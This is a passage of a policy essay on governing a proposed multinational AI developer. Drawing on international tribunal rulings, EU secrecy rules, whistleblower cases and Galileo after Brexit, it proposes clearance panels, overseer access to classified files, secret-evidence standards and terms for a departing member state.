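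Duberg then went to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff complaints against many international bodies, including CERN. He won in *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1955). The tribunal held that the director-general could refuse to renew a contract only for the good of the organization, and found that the director-general had abused this power. UNESCO's executive board challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction over his case and three similar ones, but the International Court of Justice upheld it in *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956).

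American courts took much longer to deal with the checks. In *David Ozonoff v. William P. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit found that the checks violated the free-speech rights of people applying for jobs at the World Health Organization. In *Hinton v. Devine* (E.D. Pennsylvania, 1986), a federal district judge held the order unconstitutional. The UN lawyer Mark Roy reports in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* that the judge also barred the government from advising international organizations about any American's loyalty.

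The tribunal could review whether UNESCO's director-general had used his own judgement properly in Duberg's case, because UNESCO's rules did not make Duberg's job depend on an American board's approval. NATO's rules leave no such judgement to review, so Duberg's victory would not have helped the NATO employee. A charter that made clearance an automatic condition of employment would likewise take away most of the tribunal's power.

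The charter should therefore make the developer's clearance panel responsible for each decision. A national authority that objected would have to show the panel its evidence. If the authority did not reply within six months, the panel could decide without it. An engineer who lost her clearance could take her case to the tribunal. The developer would keep paying her and give her other work until the tribunal ruled.

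A tribunal's ruling can also come too late. In April 2002, at American urging, the OPCW's members dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani. The same labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then the OPCW had a new head.

### Divided loyalties

Officials seconded from governments need closer attention than permanent staff, because their careers depend on the governments that sent them. Under one NATO job notice, an outside recruit gets a three-year contract that may become permanent, while a seconded official gets three years and can stay for up to three more only if the home authority agrees. An official who wanted that extension would hesitate to report that her own government was misusing the organization, as American intelligence misused UNSCOM.

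A joint AI developer would still need some seconded experts, especially in counter-intelligence. It could give them single, fixed terms that their governments cannot shorten, and bar them from vetting staff, classifying information or holding keys. Some good people would refuse these conditions, and governments might send less experienced officers.

Staff should also have to declare contacts with security services. The European Commission requires people with access to its secrets to report any approach they consider "suspicious or unusual". That rule would cover a stranger who offers money, but a French engineer might not think it unusual for an old friend from French intelligence to ask over lunch how training is going.

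A stricter rule would require employees to report any work-related contact with a security service, including their own country's, except for official vetting interviews. They would report to the developer's inspector, not to a national office. Spies would not comply, but the developer could dismiss an employee for hiding a meeting without having to prove what was said there.

### How overseers reach the files

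Originator control can keep information even from people whose job is to check for abuse. In the EU, a 2002 agreement lets the European Parliament's president and a five-member special committee ask to read sensitive defence documents on the Council's premises. Under the 2014 agreement on other subjects, the originator can still block access by withholding consent.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, met the same obstacle. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, had asked for a European supervisory body's report on how Europol, the EU's police agency, handled American requests for European bank data. The report contained information from the United States, which refused to consent to its release. The United States also refused to let the Ombudsman read it, and in 2014 she had to close the inquiry.

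Originator control at NATO mostly restricts disclosure to outsiders, so the founders could write a charter that counts the developer's auditors, inspectors, judges and a small committee of parliamentarians as insiders. A supplier could not then keep a file from these people just by refusing consent, though they could not publish what they read. A government that disliked this rule would know about it before supplying anything.

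The parliamentary committee should have members from every state, since a national parliament would mostly check its own government. Committee members would read files at the developer's offices and could report publicly that they had found a problem, even if they could not describe it in detail.

Auditors need an enforceable right of access. The EU's treaties entitle its Court of Auditors to any document it needs, yet in 2016 the court complained that the European Central Bank had withheld papers on banking supervision. The bank disputed the extent of the auditors' powers, and the two institutions did not settle the terms until 2019. A joint AI developer's auditors should be able to take such a dispute straight to the tribunal, because they can use spending records to discover that somebody has bought computers for a project the council never approved.

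### What judges may see, and what the accused may know

Two 2013 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice offer a good standard for secret evidence. In one, known as *Kadi II*, the EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a UN committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The court held that authorities cannot withhold evidence from the judges on grounds of secrecy. They must give solid support for at least one of their reasons, and if they refuse to show the judges secret evidence, the judges must decide without it. Kadi won because the court had only unsupported allegations before it.

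In *ZZ*, Britain refused to readmit a man with French and Algerian nationality on security grounds that it would not fully explain. The court ruled that the government must at least tell him the essence of the case against him. It could still withhold evidence that would endanger a source or reveal its methods.

For an engineer who had lost her clearance, the essence of the case against her might be that she concealed meetings with a foreign officer in 2025. She could then produce her diary or name a witness, and the developer would not have to reveal who saw her. If officials told her only that they doubted her reliability, she would not know what evidence to offer.

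British courts and tribunals use special advocates, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns but normally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. *Home Office v Mr Mohammed Shah* (2025), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, concerned an immigration officer who lost his job after losing his clearance. He alleged sex discrimination, while the Home Office cited national security reasons that it did not share with him. Special advocates argued for him in the closed part of the case. Special advocates can catch weak evidence, but they normally can't ask their client for information that might explain the evidence away. A joint AI developer should therefore use them in addition to a summary of the case.

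The founders have to create this tribunal because immunity keeps most claims against a treaty organization away from national judges. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity in German courts, partly because the workers had other reasonable ways to protect their rights. If the developer had no working tribunal, national judges might set its immunity aside. The host state's judges would be the most likely to do so, which would give the host another form of control. The tribunal must also hear cases in practice. The OPCW's dispute commission has no public record of settling any.

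### Inspectors and staff who report abuse

People inside the developer would be the first to notice most abuse. An internal inspector should be able to enter any room, read any access record and interview anyone without notice. The council would appoint the inspector for one fixed term and could dismiss her only by a large majority, with written reasons.

EU staff rules provide a model for reporting. Officials must report serious wrongdoing to their superiors or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If they hear nothing within a reasonable time, they may go to the head of another institution, such as the Parliament, or to the Ombudsman. The rules protect officials from retaliation if they report honestly.

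An American case shows where such a channel can fail. In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible. The law required the acting director of national intelligence to forward it to Congress within a week, but he followed the Justice Department's advice and did not. Atkinson told the congressional committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it after public pressure. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

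A joint AI developer's reporting channel should therefore reach the inspector, the parliamentary committee and the tribunal without passing through the Director-General or any government. The charter should also protect an engineer from prosecution at home for telling these overseers a secret. Otherwise, the country with the harshest secrecy law would in effect decide what its nationals could report.

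### What a departing member keeps

Britain's departure from the EU tested what a state loses when it leaves a shared security project. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for governments and armed forces. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to the project, and British companies had built important parts of the satellites.

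Britain, as a member, had accepted rules that require an outside country to have special agreements with the EU to use Galileo's encrypted signal. In 2018 the Commission began to exclude British firms from the most sensitive contracts, and it moved a backup security centre from England to Spain. That November Theresa May announced that British forces would not use Galileo. Her government budgeted £92 million to study a British alternative, which a later government abandoned in 2020. Britain got no refund for the satellites.

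The EU could cut Britain off because it controlled the keys that receivers need, but it could not take back what British engineers had learned. A joint AI developer would be in the same position if members used its models only through its servers. The developer could end a departing state's access within hours and issue new key pieces to the remaining members.

Because a former member is easy to cut off, the others also have leverage over any state that wants to leave. A country whose hospitals relied on the joint model would find it very hard to leave, even with good reasons. The charter could promise a departing state a year of ordinary civilian service, without access to new hazardous capabilities, while it found a replacement. It should also require both sides to keep protecting each other's secrets. After Britain left the EU, the two signed a separate agreement on classified information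 in December 2020.

Employees from the departing state pose another problem, because the developer could no longer trust their government to vet them. The regulation by the Council of the European Atomic Energy Community makes each member state responsible for vetting residents who come from outside the Community. If the developer adopted this rule, each departure would add to the number of people the host state could veto, because many of the staff would live there. Under the advisory system, the host could only object, and the developer's panel would decide.

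### Would states accept this, and would it work in a crisis?

The most serious objection is that governments would withhold secrets from a body that could overrule them. They keep their best cyber weapons out of NATO, even though originator control would protect those secrets there. The board should therefore have power only over information the developer itself produces. A government that supplied a warning about a spy would keep control of its publication and use, but could not stop the overseers from reading it. Some governments would still share less, so the developer would miss some warnings. It could manage without many of them, because most of its important secrets would come from its own models.

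A board of nine states would also be too slow in an emergency, such as testers finding that a model was helping someone attack a power grid. Security officers could stop the model and withhold information at once, but their order would lapse after 14 days unless the board confirmed it. They would still need a board vote to release weights or share a list of software flaws with a government, because these steps are rarely urgent enough to justify skipping it. But the software's maker should always be warned about the flaws.

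Adding reviewers increases the risk of a leak. If each had a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 reviewers and 22% with 50. But the largest American leaks of recent decades came from people with routine access rather than overseers. Chelsea Manning was an army analyst, Edward Snowden was a contractor and Jack Teixeira was a technician in the Air National Guard. The material overseers see would also be less dangerous, since a judge or parliamentarian needs reports and access records but not the weights. A parliamentarian's quiet leak to a friendly government is harder to detect than a document posted on the internet, so the developer should record who reads each file.

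### The combination that best limits one member

| Decision | Who makes it | What the members give up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a finding secret | Officers for 14 days, then a majority of the board, with reasons and an end date | The certainty that one state can protect itself by demanding secrecy |
| Clear an employee | The developer's panel, on national advice, with appeal to a tribunal | Some intelligence from governments that dislike being overruled |
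| Read the files | Auditors, inspectors, judges and a parliamentary committee, as insiders | A smaller circle of people who could leak |
| Cut off a departing member | The developer, after a year of ordinary service | Some bargaining power over states that want to leave |

The United States, or any other state with very strong security services, would probably resist the clearance panel most. It could reasonably argue that it knows more about foreign spies than a committee does. The other members could offer it the right to demand a second review by different panel members. But a veto would let it decide who worked on the most important models, whatever the board decided about publication.

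If the founders could secure only two of these protections, they should choose automatic expiry and the developer's control over clearances. Both work even when the smaller members are too divided or too cautious to confront the strongest one. A secret would expire without anyone organizing a vote against it, and a researcher would keep her job unless somebody produced evidence. Access for overseers comes next, because it works only if they are willing to use it.
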